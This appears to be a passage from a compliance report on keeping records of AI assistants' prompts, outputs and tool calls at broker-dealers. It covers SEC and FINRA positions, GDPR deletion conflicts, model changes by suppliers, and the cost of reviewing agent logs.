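| The broker's assistant tells a customer in a chat that the margin was 15.0% | The broker must keep the conversation |
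| An adviser emails a customer a text that a model drafted | The broker must keep the email; the prompt and unsent drafts are in dispute |
| An analyst publishes the 15.0% in research | The broker must keep the research; the prompt is in dispute |
| An analyst asks an internal tool for a private note | In dispute |

Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) reports that neither the SEC nor FINRA has stated whether a prompt or its output is a record. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, find compelling arguments on both sides. A prompt may be only a command to software, like the keystrokes with which an analyst enters (1,240 − 310) / 6,200 in a spreadsheet, which nobody archives. But a prompt can also work like a message or an internal memorandum, as when an adviser describes a client's finances and asks what to recommend. Diamond and Sheridan advise cautious firms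 to allow business use of AI only on approved, supervised platforms that preserve prompts and outputs.

The dispute is partly over one sentence by FINRA, which states that monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting". Some commentators treat this as an extension of the recordkeeping rules. Archive Intel's *What FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Means for AI and Recordkeeping* argues that it is advice on governing AI systems, listed alongside testing and bias checks, and does not turn prompts into communications. Archive Intel sells archiving software, so it would benefit from a broad duty, although it does urge firms to archive the notes that AI assistants write after client meetings. The wording supports Archive Intel's reading, since FINRA does not phrase duties as "may include". The same FINRA report is firmer on chatbots and refers to retaining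 their sessions with investors.

The position could change. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the SEC is considering changes to brokers' recordkeeping requirements.

Even a broad duty to keep prompts and outputs would not require the full record in the first table. A broker could hand over the complete chat and still not know which filing the model used, which system prompt applied or whether a calculator did the division.

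### Privacy

A full log collects sensitive data in one place. The record of the 15.0% figure contains little personal information, but the chat with the customer who has $18,000 includes the amount of her savings and her plan to buy a home. FINRA warns that agents working on sensitive data may store or disclose it unintentionally.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids firms to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires, and it lets people ask for deletion. A firm may refuse if EU law or a member state's law obliges it to keep the data. An American retention rule does not qualify, and a log that the firm keeps by choice needs some other justification. The log fields that firms record voluntarily, which make reconstruction possible, are therefore the hardest to defend against a deletion request.

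Firms can reduce the conflict between keeping audit logs and deleting client data by storing the data separately, with its own deletion date, and putting only a reference in the log. After the data is deleted, an auditor can still see that the system read a client's record at 10:42 and ran a certain calculation, but cannot check the values.

### Suppliers that withhold details

A firm that runs an open model can archive the model itself. Most firms in the Cambridge survey rely on outside suppliers and can record only what those suppliers return. In *DFAH-Bench*, the responses carried the expected model names, but Khatchadourian could not verify which model weights had processed each request.

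Contracts can require a fixed model version and notice of changes. A firm can also ask the model the same 50 questions every day and compare the answers. A sudden shift suggests an update, but batching alone will cause some differences, so the firm has to know the normal variation first. Neither measure helps reconstruct an answer once the supplier has retired the model. Because new versions appear every few months, that is likely to happen within the three years that a broker must keep a customer's chat, leaving only the stored record.

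### Long runs and logs that nobody reads

Storing the records is cheap, but people have limited time to review them. At 100 kilobytes per answer, 1,000 answers a day for 250 working days come to 25 gigabytes a year. The leading agents in the FrontierFinance test made about 16 tool calls per question, so 1,000 questions a day would produce about 16,000 calls to trace.

Automatic alerts reduce reviewers' work only if they are selective. Flagging every case in which repeated runs reach the same decision by different routes would produce too many alerts. In *DFAH-Bench*, it would have flagged 67% of the cases where all runs agreed on the decision for GPT-5.6 Terra and 69% for Claude Sonnet 5. A reviewer who received all of these would soon ignore them. Khatchadourian suggests sorting the differences into harmless variation, possible failures of control and unresolved cases, but has not tested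 whether this helps or what it costs.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, proposes that ordinary software produce the evidence, a language model sort it and draft findings, and a person sign off on them. The survey recommends sending the reviewer to the underlying records instead of the model's summary, because people tend to trust automated output too much (automation bias) and models that monitor other models can rely on superficial cues. It reports no trial of this process.

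A firm can test whether its records suffice by picking ten old answers at random each month and asking an employee who had no part in them to explain, from the stored files alone, where each figure came from. If the employee can trace a figure of 15.0% to three cells and a formula but cannot find out which system prompt was in force, the firm knows it needs to record the system prompt with each answer.
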